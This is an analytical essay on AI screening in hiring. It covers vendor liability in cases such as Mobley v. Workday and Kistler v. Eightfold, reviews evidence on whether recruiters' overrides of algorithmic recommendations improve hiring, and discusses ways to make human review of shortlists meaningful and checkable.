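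She also tested Workday's position with a hypothetical case in which a vendor knows that its tool screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, but the employers using it do not. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know about this to be liable for intentional discrimination. If the vendor could not be liable as an agent, apparently nobody would be liable, which would be a practical example of what philosophers call a responsibility gap.

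Workday claims that employers make the decisions, and Mobley's reply relies partly on timing. He applied for one job at 12.55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later. Lin, who had to assume at that stage that his factual allegations were true, held that rejections in the middle of the night made it plausible that the process was automated.

A fast rejection is good evidence that no recruiter read the application, but it does not show what caused the rejection. A knockout question can reject someone within seconds, and if the employer wrote the question, the vendor's software has only applied the employer's rule. By Lin's reasoning, Workday would then resemble the maker of the spreadsheet. To hold Workday liable, Mobley needs evidence that its software evaluated him.

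The 2024 ruling was only a partial victory for Mobley. Lin rejected the theory that Workday was an employment agency, because it screens people who have already found the job rather than finding workers for employers. She also dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination.

### From one applicant to 15,000

In its *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California allowed Mobley to invite others to join his age discrimination claim. The collective covers people aged 40 and over who have applied for jobs since September 2020 and whom Workday's AI "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" but did not recommend. The result must also have either reached the employer or been an automatic rejection.

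Workday objected that it makes no recommendations, so nobody could belong to a group of people denied them. The court pointed to Workday's website, which advertised "job recommendations", and to its Candidate Skills Match feature, which labels applicants' skills as a "strong", "good", "fair" or "low" match for the job. A "low" label could count as denying someone a recommendation, even if the software cannot reject anyone by itself. The court left the parties to work out whether "good" or "fair" could count as well.

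Workday also argued that employers use its features differently, or not at all. The court replied that whether the system disadvantages people over 40 is a question common to the whole group, however much weight each employer gives the results. An applicant who wants the court to stop a practice need only show that she had to compete on unequal terms, but one who wants damages may have to show more, including that she was qualified.

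This ruling decided very little about whether Workday discriminates. At the preliminary stage, the applicants needed only substantial allegations that they were in a similar position, and the ruling only allowed them to send out notices. Workday could still ask the court to break up the group once both sides had gathered evidence.

### The rulings and motions of 2026

In March 2026 Lin ruled that the federal age discrimination law lets job applicants, not only employees, bring disparate impact claims. HR Dive, a trade publication, reports that Workday had relied on Congress's failed attempts to amend the law to cover applicants. In July, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, Lin refused to let Workday appeal this point before the case ends. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere in the country have taken the opposite view, so a later appeal could still remove the age claim.

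On 22 June 2026 Judge Lin allowed claims against Workday under California's employment discrimination law to continue. The applicants had alleged that Workday designs and runs its tools from its Californian headquarters, and Lin found this enough of a connection to the state, even for applicants who live elsewhere (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*). She relied on *Raines v. U.S. Healthworks*, a 2023 decision of California's Supreme Court, under which a business that carries out regulated hiring work for an employer is directly liable for its own part in it. An applicant who sues a vendor in California does not first have to prove that the employer is liable.

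The same ruling allowed a disability claim alleging that the software picks up signs of illness, such as medical leave. It removed an Asian American applicant's race claim and a theory about how Workday hires its own staff, because the applicants did not have permission to add them. The judge only let claims continue, although ITPro's *'The claims in the suit are false'* reported that she had given the go-ahead for a class action.

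The applicants asked for class certification in September. They argue that the case is too expensive and complex for people to bring individually, according to Hoff's *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class* (2026). On 10 November Workday opposed the request and asked the court to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Workday calls itself a vendor that "made none of the decisions they challenge", according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). It argues that the court could only judge job by job whether it acted as an agent, because recruiters and managers at each employer decide whom to reject.

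The recruiter's role may help Workday more against a group claim than against a single applicant's. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court refused to let about 1.5 million women sue Wal-Mart together, largely because local managers had discretion over the disputed decisions. But the court also said that everyone who had faced the same biased test could sue as a class. Workday's case therefore resembles *Dukes* if recruiters' choices vary from job to job, but is closer to the court's example of a biased test if its software screened everyone in much the same way before recruiters chose.

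Besides its legal arguments, Workday claims in its filings that there is no evidence its AI ever assessed most of the 15,000 applicants. It also says that applicants reported the same rejections or silence from 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not. If so, the rejections show little about the features, since many applicants hear nothing from any employer. But the comparison relies on the applicants' own declarations and does not measure whether the features changed older applicants' chances.

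Lin is due to hear both requests on 9 March 2027. If she breaks up the group suing over age, Workday wants its members' claims dismissed but would leave them free to sue individually, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026). Few people would pay for an expert and years of litigation over one unsuccessful application.

By late November 2026, no court had found that:

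- Workday's tools put any protected group at a disadvantage;
- Workday acted as an agent for any particular employer;
- one of its scores caused Mobley or anyone else to lose a job.

### Vendors in the UK and the EU

Vendors' liability is less clear in Britain. The Equality Act covers agents and people who knowingly help someone else to discriminate, so an applicant could make an argument similar to Mobley's. A vendor would reply that it sold a product and did not act on the employer's behalf. It would also be hard to prove that a vendor knowingly helped if it did not know how its tool affected different groups.

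From 9 December 2026, EU countries must apply a new product liability directive that treats software as a product. It covers injury, property damage and loss of data, but people cannot claim under it for discrimination alone. The GDPR may be more useful. Under the GDPR, a vendor that is only a processor is liable if it breaches its own duties or departs from the employer's instructions, while a controller has wider liability.

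### A score as a consumer report

The plaintiffs in *Kistler v. Eightfold*, filed in a California state court in January 2026, do not have to prove discrimination. Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik are suing Eightfold, a vendor of AI hiring software. They allege that it collects information about applicants from outside their applications, rates their likelihood of success from zero to five, and supplies the result to employers. They say this makes the rating a consumer report under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, which covers background reports for employers as well as credit reports. Eightfold denies the claims and says its data comes from candidates and its customers.

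If the act applies, an employer must tell the applicant that it will obtain a report and get her written permission. Before rejecting her because of the report, it must give her a copy. The company that produced the report must follow reasonable procedures to make it as accurate as possible and investigate any information she disputes. An employer about to reject 940 people because of their scores would first have to send each of them a copy of their report.

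Liability under the Fair Credit Reporting Act depends largely on whether the vendor is a "consumer reporting agency", meaning that it regularly gathers or evaluates information about people to supply reports to others. A vendor that only runs an employer's own applications through software can argue that it supplies a tool, not a report. That argument is harder to make if the vendor adds information from elsewhere. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, advised in 2024 that algorithmic scores for hiring could be consumer reports, but withdrew the guidance in 2025. Courts can still reach the same conclusion from the act itself.

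A win for Kistler would help applicants whom a tool has simply misjudged. Someone who scored low because the software missed two of her jobs could dispute the score, whatever her race, sex or age.

### The recruitment agency

An agency that finds candidates is in a weaker legal position than Workday because it fits the US legal definition of an employment agency. US law prohibits it from refusing to refer people because of a protected characteristic. If it also rejects applicants on an employer's behalf, it may be liable as the employer's agent.

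The UK's Equality Act likewise applies directly to agencies that find people work or supply workers to employers. An agency cannot excuse applying a discriminatory requirement by saying that the client set it, though this is the usual reply. However, an agent has a defence if the client told it that the practice was lawful and it was reasonable to believe this.

The recruitment agency may be the only party that could have noticed that a shortlist was discriminatory or wrong. If it runs one screening tool for 30 clients, each client receives a few names and knows nothing about the applicants who were left out. The clients can still be liable for what the agency does with their authority.

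### The individual recruiter

A recruiter who uses an AI screening tool is unlikely to be held personally liable under the main US federal discrimination laws. In *Miller v. Maxwell's* (1993), the federal appeals court for California and other western states held that individual supervisors are not liable under Title VII or the age discrimination law. The court reasoned that Congress, having exempted small employers, would not have meant to make individual employees pay, and that a liable employer will control its own staff. However, an older civil rights law allows claims against individuals for intentional race discrimination, and some states' laws cover people who help an employer to discriminate.

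British recruiters are more exposed to personal liability. An employee who discriminates in the course of her work can be personally liable alongside her employer, and an applicant can name her in the claim. She has a defence if her employer told her that the practice was lawful and she reasonably relied on that. A vendor's claim that its product is free of bias would count only if her employer repeated it to her. In EU countries, personal liability depends on national law.

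The British rule creates some risk of making the recruiter a moral crumple zone. It can also make a recruiter liable when they deserve blame, for example if they noticed that the tool was rejecting nearly all the older applicants and kept using it. In practice, applicants have good reason to pursue the employer, which can afford to pay.

### What changed in US federal policy

In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to give disparate impact the lowest enforcement priority they could. The EEOC, which had filed a brief supporting Mobley in 2024, told its staff to close complaints based only on disparate impact by the end of September 2025. A president cannot repeal disparate impact by executive order, because Congress wrote it into Title VII in 1991. A lawyer on *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast from the law firm Duane Morris, therefore overstated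 the order's effect by describing it as "outlawing" the theory, at least in EEOC actions.

Applicants can therefore still sue. They must first file a complaint with the EEOC, but if the agency closes it, they can take the case to court themselves. They would then have no investigator with the power to demand the employer's records, which is a serious loss when the main evidence is data about other applicants.

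States can enforce their own laws. The California and Illinois rules described earlier do not depend on federal policy, and New Jersey adopted detailed disparate impact regulations in December 2025. An applicant's chance of official help now depends more on where she lives or where the employer and vendor do business.

### What a contract can change

A contract between a vendor and an employer can determine who pays for a claim. The vendor may promise that its tool complies with the law, or agree to indemnify the employer (reimburse it for claims). The vendor will usually want to cap what it pays and exclude problems caused by the employer's own settings.

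Suppose an employer pays $500,000 to settle a claim, and its contract caps the vendor's liability at a year's fees of $120,000. The employer bears the remaining $380,000. The vendor may pay nothing if it can show that the employer chose the cut-off that led to the claim. The applicants' rights are the same in either case, because they never agreed to the contract.

Indemnity terms matter in the US because an employer that loses a Title VII case may have no other way to recover money from someone who shared the blame. The Supreme Court held in 1981 that the act gives employers no right to a contribution from others. But in 2010 a federal appeals court refused to let a property developer pass the whole cost of breaking housing and disability laws to its architect, because this would weaken the developer's incentive to comply. An employer could face the same objection if it tried to pass all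 its liability to a vendor. Under the GDPR, by contrast, a party that has paid full compensation can recover the shares owed by others who were responsible.

Contracts also determine who can investigate. The 2025 ruling noted that Workday's customer contracts bar it from looking at applicants' confidential data without a court order. This protects applicants' privacy, but it gives a vendor a reason not to know how its tool treats different groups. An employer can negotiate for test results, access to scores and help with complaints, but this will be harder after someone brings a claim, when the vendor may be an opponent.

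### What an applicant must prove and cannot see

An American applicant with a disparate impact claim has to identify the practice, show that her group is at a significant disadvantage, and show that the practice caused it. Other people hold almost all the evidence she needs.

| What she needs to know | Who is likely to know it |
|---|---|
| Whether the employer switched the tool on for this job | Employer and usually vendor |
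| What score or label she received | Employer, and vendor if it has access |
| How often the tool selects people in her group and in others | Whoever can combine the scores with applicants' age, sex or race |
| Whether the tool caused the difference | An expert with data on the whole selection process |

The applicants in *Mobley* have had trouble at each step, even with lawyers and court orders. According to Bot Mutiny, Workday says the applicants' expert did not analyse age, because the data they obtained does not include it, and declined to give an opinion on causation. Workday says publicly that it rigorously tests its products for bias. However, Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that in May 2026 a magistrate judge denied the applicants its bias-testing data, because Workday's lawyers had curated it and lawyer-client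 privilege protected it.

Many applicants never bring a claim. Experts cited in *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi*, a Reuters report carried by Boursorama, think there have been few lawsuits partly because applicants do not know that employers use AI. Applicants who suspect that AI was used may be wrong, or may lose for another reason. *Hiring Bias Rulings Show Employer Risks Beyond AI* (Haldar and Lawrence-Hardy, 2026) describes two recent cases in which nobody had to establish whether the employer had used AI.

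Applicants have less to prove under British law. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), ethnic minority and older civil servants had passed a promotion test at much lower rates than their colleagues, and nobody knew why. The UK Supreme Court held that they did not have to explain why. This would help an applicant screened by a tool that nobody can fully explain, although she would still need the pass rates. Once she has facts from which a tribunal could infer discrimination, the employer must disprove it.

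EU law also shifts the burden of proof in this way, but it does not guarantee an applicant access to the facts. In *Meister* (2012), a rejected applicant asked an employer whom it had hired and on what criteria. The EU's Court of Justice held that she had no right to this information, though a national court could consider the employer's refusal to answer.

A rejected applicant in the US also has limited time to complain to the EEOC, generally 180 or 300 days depending on the state. If she learns two years later that a tool scored her application, it may be too late for her to find out the score.

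## Does human discretion lead to better or fairer hiring?

Data protection law treats a recruiter's involvement as a protection for applicants. Whether it protects them in practice depends on how well recruiters choose. If a recruiter's judgement is worse than the tool's, good applicants would be better off if she had less discretion to depart from the tool's recommendation.

### The argument for limiting overrides

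Recruiters have biases of their own. Kaya and Bogers cite research on a recruitment platform where people from immigrant and minority backgrounds received 4% to 19% fewer messages from recruiters than other citizens. Giving recruiters the final say does not reliably remove a tool's bias, since most participants in the experiment by Wilson and colleagues followed its biased recommendations.

Recruiters are also inconsistent. Two recruiters may judge the same CV differently, and the same recruiter may change her mind about it a week later. Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, cites research in which irrelevant factors such as the weather and sports results influenced people's decisions. Psychologists call this variation noise. Rejecting an applicant because of noise is no fairer than rejecting one because software misread their CV.

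When a manager overrides the tool's ranking, the decision usually affects two applicants. If the manager has ten places and gives one to someone the tool ranked low, someone it ranked higher misses out. The second applicant is easy to overlook because people rarely describe this kind of loss as a harm caused by human judgement.

The case against limiting overrides is that a recruiter may have information the tool lacks. She may have learned in a phone call, for example, that an applicant ran a department under a modest job title. Restricting overrides will make hiring worse if most of them rest on knowledge like this, and better if most rest on bias or overconfidence.

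### Managers who overruled a hiring test

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that hired people for low-skilled service work, similar to data entry or call-centre jobs. Applicants filled in a long online questionnaire about their skills, personality and likely behaviour at work, and software rated them green, yellow or red. Managers saw the rating and could also use CVs and interviews. The firms encouraged managers to consider the rating but let them hire whomever they preferred.

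The firms introduced the test in different places at different times, so people hired with and without it could be compared. Those hired with its help stayed about 25% longer. Longer stays mattered to the firms because half of their workers left within 99 days, after several weeks of paid training.

Hoffman and colleagues then counted exceptions, meaning cases where a manager hired someone with a lower rating and left out someone with a higher one. Suppose five greens, three yellows and two reds apply for three jobs, and the manager hires two greens and a yellow. She has put the yellow ahead of three greens, which makes three exceptions. She could have made at most 19, by hiring both reds and one yellow, so her exception rate is:

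3 ÷ 19 = 16%

The average rate was 22%, across 445 managers and about 91,000 hires. Managers whose rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed for 6% to 7% less time, even compared with managers at the same location. In the six firms that supplied figures for output per hour, there was no sign that these managers were accepting shorter stays in exchange for faster workers.

Some applicants whom a manager had passed over got a job at the same firm a month or more later, so the researchers could compare how long they stayed with how long the people hired ahead of them stayed. Green applicants stayed about 4% longer than the yellow applicants hired ahead of them, though that estimate is imprecise. Applicants whom managers had passed over for a red applicant stayed 12% to 14% longer than the red applicant did.

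This is good evidence that many exceptions were mistakes, but managers did not receive discretion at random. The data also show hires, not offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green had declined the job appears to have overruled the test. The result held among groups of applicants with enough greens to fill every post, which makes this explanation less likely.

All the managers in the study could make exceptions, so it supports allowing fewer exceptions more strongly than it supports allowing none. Hoffman and colleagues warn that limiting exceptions could demoralise managers and would be bad for those who do have useful private information. They also expect a manager's judgement to be worth more in skilled, complex work. The test's vendor had checked which answers predicted success in this job, which an employer who asks a chatbot for a percentage match has not done.

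### Interviews for applicants whom recruiters would have rejected

Cowgill's field experiment is closer to AI screening, because the software read CVs and the jobs were skilled. A large company received about 40,000 applications for software engineering jobs. It trained an algorithm on four years of past applications to predict who would get an offer. The algorithm estimated that about 800 applicants had at least a 10% chance of an offer.

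A random half of the 800 applicants the algorithm picked got an interview automatically. The company's human screeners reviewed the other half as usual, along with everyone the algorithm had not picked. Interviewers did not know which candidates had skipped human screening.

The screeners would have chosen about half of the 800 anyway. The automatic interviews brought in roughly another 30%, whom the software had chosen but the screeners would not have. Of this group, 37% passed their interviews. Cowgill reports that they were 14% more likely to get an offer than applicants whom both the software and the screeners had chosen, and 18% more likely to accept one. Once hired, they were more productive, by 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations. The gains came mostly from applicants with unusual backgrounds, such as those without a prestigious degree, a referral or previous experience.

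He found no group of applicants for whom the screeners' judgement was the better guide. His 2020 draft leaves some of the comparison figures blank, so the exact sizes are provisional.

The software in this experiment could give someone an interview but could not refuse one. The results therefore show that it found good people whom recruiters had missed. The evidence for letting it reject people is more indirect. Applicants it ranked low tended to do worse when screeners sent them to interview anyway, but nobody interviewed the applicants whom neither the software nor the screeners had selected. The company also made an offer to everyone who passed, so interviewing one more applicant did not reduce anyone else's chances. If an employer has only 12 interview slots, giving one to an applicant means another misses out.

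Cowgill argues that software trained on recruiters' decisions could be less biased than the recruiters because their inconsistency helps it learn. Suppose that applicants from little-known colleges pass the interview 60% of the time and those from famous colleges 30%, but a recruiter choosing between one of each prefers the applicant from the famous college. The software's training data show only which applicants received an offer.

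| How often the recruiter picks the little-known college | Offers to little-known college | Offers to famous college | What the software learns to prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of the time | 0.4 × 60% = 24% | 0.6 × 30% = 18% | Little-known college |
| 20% of the time | 0.2 × 60% = 12% | 0.8 × 30% = 24% | Famous college |

In the first case, the recruiter's decisions vary enough for the software to learn that she is wrong. In the second, the software copies her bias and applies it every time, so applicants from little-known colleges lose even the one-in-five chance they had. The same method can correct one employer's bias and entrench another's. An employer cannot find out which has happened by checking how well the software reproduces past decisions, because software that copies a consistent bias will reproduce them very well.

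Cowgill's result also does not transfer easily to a general language model, which has not learned from the employer's own records. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* summarises an experiment in which leading models favoured women and marked down Black men with identical qualifications. Anyone who wants to limit recruiters' overrides of such a model would have to show that recruiters do worse than the model.

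### When AI interviews and people decide

In more recent experiments, AI interviews applicants instead of screening their CVs. A fit score rearranges information the recruiter could have read herself, while an interview produces new information. If hiring improves, the new information may be the reason, so the result is little evidence of whether software reads CVs well.

*Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025), first circulated as *Better Together*, reports experiments on the recruitment platform micro1. In the first, 1,108 applicants for four technical jobs completed a 30- to 40-minute AI interview. Half were randomly assigned to recruiters who saw only the CV and a keyword-based score, and the other half to recruiters who also saw a report on the AI interview. The recruiters shortlisted 140 applicants for a final interview, which 108 attended.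 The hiring managers who conducted these interviews did not know about the reports.

If the 32 who did not attend count as failures, 46% of those shortlisted with the report passed, against 29% of those shortlisted without it. The difference is 17.5 percentage points, with a wide margin of error (from about 1 to 34 points).

The second experiment used the AI interview in an ordinary recruitment process for a junior engineer. It began with 34,493 applicants, and recruiters shortlisted 35 from each group. The pass rate, counted the same way, was 20 percentage points higher with AI interviews, but with only 70 finalists the difference could be due to chance. The estimates are larger after adjusting for applicants' characteristics. Nobody measured how the successful applicants performed at work. Two of the researchers are affiliated with micro1.

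People drew up every shortlist in these experiments, so neither tested the effect of removing discretion. The experiments varied the information available to recruiters, who seem to have used it sensibly. Those who saw the reports picked applicants with lower keyword scores and stronger demonstrated skills, which, if anything, counts against relying on the keyword score.

Aka and colleagues estimate that applicants spent about 53 hours in AI interviews for every hour that recruiters saved. In the second experiment, only a quarter of those invited completed the interview. Recruiters could have considered the others but didn't.

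*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports the largest experiment of this kind, in which a recruitment firm randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants to an interview with a recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The jobs were entry-level customer service posts in the Philippines, according to ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025). Human recruiters made every hiring decision after evaluating the interview and the results of a standardised test.

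Applicants whom the AI interviewed were 12% more likely to get an offer than those interviewed by a human. Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025), which reprints the abstract, adds that they were 18% more likely to start work and 17% more likely to still be there after 30 days. These figures are based on all applicants, not just those who were hired. Since the last two rose by almost the same amount, the firm got more workers who were about as likely to stay for 30 days, which professional recruiters had not predicted.

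Recruiters took about twice as long to review the AI interviews, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*, so some of the improvement may come from slower reading. The trial's registration, Jabarian and Henkel's *Voice AI and Job Interviews* (2025), shows that applicants had already passed an initial screening, so the experiment provides no evidence about the people rejected at that stage.

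Two experiments on recruitment for technology jobs are less favourable to human judgement. In *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026), an AI assessment of interviews predicted applicants' later success in finding work substantially better than human recruiters. But Aka and colleagues report that requiring the interview cut the number of applicants who continued by about 53%, and the best qualified were among the most likely to leave. An earlier paper by Avery and co-authors found that evaluators rated women lower than men, but the gap closed when evaluators saw the applicants' AI scores. That result supports giving evaluators a score to consider, but doesn't show that they should have to follow it.

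### Gender balance at a Danish job portal

The study most favourable to human involvement comes from Jobindex, where recruiters can look at the software's recommendations before searching themselves. Kaya and Bogers used 27 months of records, covering 58,765 jobs, to compare selection rates for women and men in the database. As with the impact ratio in a bias audit, a ratio of 1 means that both had the same chance of being selected. If Jobindex had contacted the top names on the software's list, the ratio would have been 0.699. The table shows the results when recruiters chose.

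| Stage | Recruiters ignored the recommendations | Recruiters looked at them, then searched |
|---|---|---|
| Summary seen | 0.687 | 0.734 |
| CV opened | 0.693 | 0.783 |
| Person contacted | 0.813 | 0.854 |

Women fared better with recruiters than with the software alone, and best when recruiters used both. The ratio also rose at each stage, which fits the idea that more careful consideration leads to fairer choices. Using both had a modest advantage over searching alone, 0.041 on these averages, although the paper's text gives 0.063.

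Recruiters chose when to look at the recommendations, so the difference may come from the jobs they were filling rather than from the recommendations. The ratio also compares everyone in the database, whatever their occupation. If most of the electricians are men, a search for electricians will produce a low ratio even if the recruiter isn't biased. The study didn't include data on who got hired, so it can't show that the more balanced lists were better, though candidates responded positively no less often when the lists were more balanced.

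The software's record may reflect the choices of earlier recruiters. Kaya and Bogers suggest that it learned from a period when recruiters could still see candidates' names and photographs, which the portal has since removed from search results.

### What these results leave out

None of these studies observed how applicants rejected by both the tool and the recruiter would have performed. Cowgill's design comes closest, because it gave interviews to people recruiters would have rejected. Some of the measures also depend on the preferences of those doing the hiring. If interviewers prefer people like themselves, software that predicts their decisions will look accurate. Tenure and output depend less on those preferences, though someone may leave after 99 days because the job is bad.

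Ordinary screening software widens the gap in an employer's knowledge because it favours groups that have already succeeded at the firm, so the employer never learns about anyone else. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2020) built an alternative that gives applicants credit for how good they might turn out to be, to help the employer learn about groups it has rarely hired.

Studies of single employers also miss what happens when many of them use the same tool. Suppose five employers each wrongly reject 20% of the good applicants. If their errors are unrelated, the chance that a good applicant is rejected by all five is:

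0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.00032, or about 1 in 3,000

If all five employers use one tool that makes the same mistake about the same person, the chance that all five wrongly reject an applicant is 1 in 5. Each employer's error rate is 20% whether or not they share a tool, so none of them would notice a difference. But when they share one, a single mistake can shut an applicant out of an occupation rather than one job.

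Many employers can use the same hiring tools. In the data Bommasani and colleagues analysed, 156 employers used a single vendor. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that employers who all adopt the same algorithm can make worse hires collectively, even if it is more accurate than each employer's own method. Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022) that the wrong lies in the scale, because an employer may be entitled to one arbitrary decision, but arbitrarily excluding the same person from a large share of opportunities needs a justification.

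Real cases will usually fall between 1 in 3,000 and 1 in 5. Vendors may tailor a tool to each employer, so its errors differ between employers. Recruiters' errors overlap too, since an applicant with a foreign name may face the same prejudice at every firm. Human discretion adds some variety, but so would using a mixture of tools or interviewing a few rejected applicants picked at random. Cowgill notes that employers learn more from such deliberate experiments than from recruiters' accidental inconsistency.

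The third omission is whether rejected applicants receive an explanation, which measures of tenure and interview success don't record. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues in *The Right to Explanation* (2022) that people subject to an institution's decisions need explanations so that they can speak up for their own interests. A rejected applicant could use one to correct a mistake, gain a missing qualification or stop applying for jobs she won't get, so she may need one even when the rejection was correct.

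Before employers had screening tools, recruiters often gave no reasons for their decisions, and the reasons they did give weren't always the real ones. An explanation of how software scored an applicant can also mislead. Cowgill points out that an algorithm may subtract points for inexperience and still help inexperienced applicants, if recruiters used to penalise them more. An applicant who hears that she lost points for inexperience might then wrongly conclude that a person would have treated her better.

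### Accuracy against answerability

Someone who cares most about accurate selection would let recruiters override a tool only when their overrides have proved better than its recommendations. Short of banning overrides, employers could, as Hoffman and colleagues suggest, restrict the managers who make the most exceptions, give managers feedback on the people they hire, or tie managers' pay more closely to results. On this view, human involvement has no value in itself. A recruiter's review that makes selection worse harms the employer and the better applicants who lose their places.

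People who care most about accountability think someone must be able to explain why each applicant was rejected, and to correct the decision if the reason was bad. A rejection affects the applicant's livelihood, and "your score was 58" is not a reason she can dispute. She might accept that the tool is right more often than recruiters are and still object that nobody knows whether it was right about her.

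The two positions conflict most sharply when a tool selects well but nobody can explain it. Suppose it finds 60 good workers in every 100 hires, while a simple points table finds 55. With the table, an employer can give each rejected applicant a reason but makes five fewer good hires. A defender of accuracy would say that five applicants who deserved jobs were turned away so that everyone else could have an explanation.

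Cowgill found that a much simpler formula could recover 70% to 90% of his algorithm's productivity benefit. But an employer would first need the complicated model to work out the formula, and nobody knows whether a simple formula would do as well for other jobs.

They also disagree about the 940 applicants whom the recruiter in the earlier example rejected unread. If the tool is good, a defender of accuracy sees no reason to spend 47 hours reading their applications, and thinks the employer can answer for its policy by publishing how it tested the tool. A defender of answerability would reply that the tool's good average results don't explain why a particular applicant was rejected. This defender could accept a rule that the employer can explain and correct, such as a requirement for a nursing licence, but not a score that the employer can't explain or correct.

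Neither side sees value in a recruiter who approves the shortlist without reviewing it, because her approval adds no information to what the tool provided and she can't explain the result. Both also have reason to distrust an override that nobody can justify, because a candidate who loses her place that way has as good a claim to an explanation as anyone the software rejected.

They should also agree about clear errors of fact. If a recruiter sees that the software missed two of an applicant's jobs, correcting the record makes the selection more accurate and gives the applicant a proper answer. The case is harder when the recruiter has the same facts as the tool but gives more weight to one of them, such as five years on building sites. A defender of accuracy would ask how the recruiter's earlier choices of that kind had turned out, but most employers have never checked.

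## How can a recruiter's review be made real and checked?

An employer can learn little from its ordinary records about how carefully a recruiter reviewed a shortlist. In the example of 1,000 applicants, the records show that she invited 12 and rejected 988. To learn whether she can tell a good recommendation from a bad one, her employer has to change how she works or test her.

Researchers call this skill appropriate reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how studies measure it, defines it as telling correct from incorrect advice and acting accordingly.

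### Reading the application before the score

The software can hide the score until the recruiter has read the application and recorded a provisional decision, so that the score can't influence her first impression. It can then show her the score and let her change her decision.

Some of the most useful evidence comes from veterinary radiology. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 radiologists to check 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings, with help from an AI tool. Some saw the tool's answers alongside the X-ray, while others had to make a provisional diagnosis first. Those who decided first agreed with the tool less often, whether it was right or wrong. They took no longer and rarely changed their diagnosis after seeing the tool's answers.

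Deciding first therefore made the radiologists more independent, but not more accurate. The tool outperformed them, and those who saw its answers from the start did marginally better than those who decided first. Those who decided first were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the tool. Fogliato and colleagues summarise earlier experiments with laypeople. One found marginal gains from deciding first, another found no difference, and a third found that people followed wrong advice less often.

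The finding about time may not apply to recruitment. The radiologists had to examine every X-ray in either case, but a recruiter with a screening tool leaves most applications unopened, and reading all 1,000 before seeing any scores would take her 50 hours. Hiding the scores also doesn't help if she receives only shortlisted files, because she knows before reading them that the tool recommended each one.

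Recording a first decision before the recruiter sees the tool's recommendation also helps the employer measure the tool's influence. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), an experiment on advice from several AI systems, compares people's judgements before and after they see the advice. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), an experiment with online workers, uses the same order. It explains that if people see the recommendation first and agree with it, nobody can tell whether it influenced them.

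### Showing reasons and uncertainty

Explaining a score takes less of the recruiter's time than having her read everything, but the evidence from recruitment is discouraging. Cecil, Lermer and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice*, ran five experiments with 1,403 students and human resources employees. Participants judged whether 16 applicants met the criteria for head of quality management at a company in the car industry, and half of them did. Most participants received advice, which was wrong for about a quarter of the CVs.

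Without advice, participants were right 68% to 73% of the time, depending on the experiment. Correct advice raised this to between 71% and 78%, and wrong advice lowered it to between 56% and 63%.

In three of the experiments, some participants also saw an explanation of the AI's advice. Two used heatmaps that coloured the words supposedly important to the advice, and the third used charts showing how fully the applicant met each criterion. Average accuracy was less than two percentage points higher with an explanation than without one. People still followed wrong advice, even with the charts, which should have been easy to check against the CV.

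Asking recruiters whether they find a tool's explanations useful is a poor way to test those explanations, because people who followed wrong advice rated it about as highly as people who followed correct advice.

Showing the AI's uncertainty may work better. *Engaging with AI* (2025) tested several aids for people who make decisions with AI. When people could see how confident the AI was, they followed it more when it was right and less when it was wrong. With some of the other aids, people still tended to follow wrong advice.

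A fit score of 78% rates how well the applicant suits the job, not how likely the software is to be right. An employer could get a rough idea of the software's consistency by having it score each CV several times, as Privacy International did. A recruiter who saw widely varying scores would have a reason to open the file. However, the software can also give the same wrong score every time.

A recruiter can use a warning about a specific fault to identify which applicants need her attention. Gaube and colleagues give an example in the hiring appendix to their 2026 framework for human oversight. Software transcribes applicants' recorded interviews and rates each applicant's fit from 0% to 100%. Poor sound causes transcription errors, especially for people whose first language isn't English, and these errors can lower an applicant's score. A separate tool therefore monitors sound quality and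 transcription errors. If it detects a problem, the hiring manager can ignore the score and assess the applicant herself.

This is more useful than a general reminder that software makes mistakes, but it works only for faults that someone has anticipated. The example is also only a proposed design, and Gaube and colleagues did not test whether managers would act on the warnings.

### Reading a sample of the rejected pool

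Reading all 940 rejected applications would take the recruiter 47 hours, but reading a random sample of 60 would take three hours, the same as reading the shortlist.

Suppose the tool wrongly rejected 5% of the 940, or 47 people, meaning that a careful recruiter would have invited them. The probability that a random sample of 60 includes at least one of them is about:

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ = 0.95, or 95%

The recruiter also has to recognise the mistake. If she recognises only half of the wrongly rejected applicants whose files she reads, her chance of finding at least one falls to 78%. She would need to read about 120 files, which takes six hours, to bring it back to 95%.

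If she finds nobody who was wrongly rejected, the tool may still be making mistakes. With an error rate of 1%, it would have wrongly rejected about nine people, and a sample of 60 would miss all of them more than half the time.

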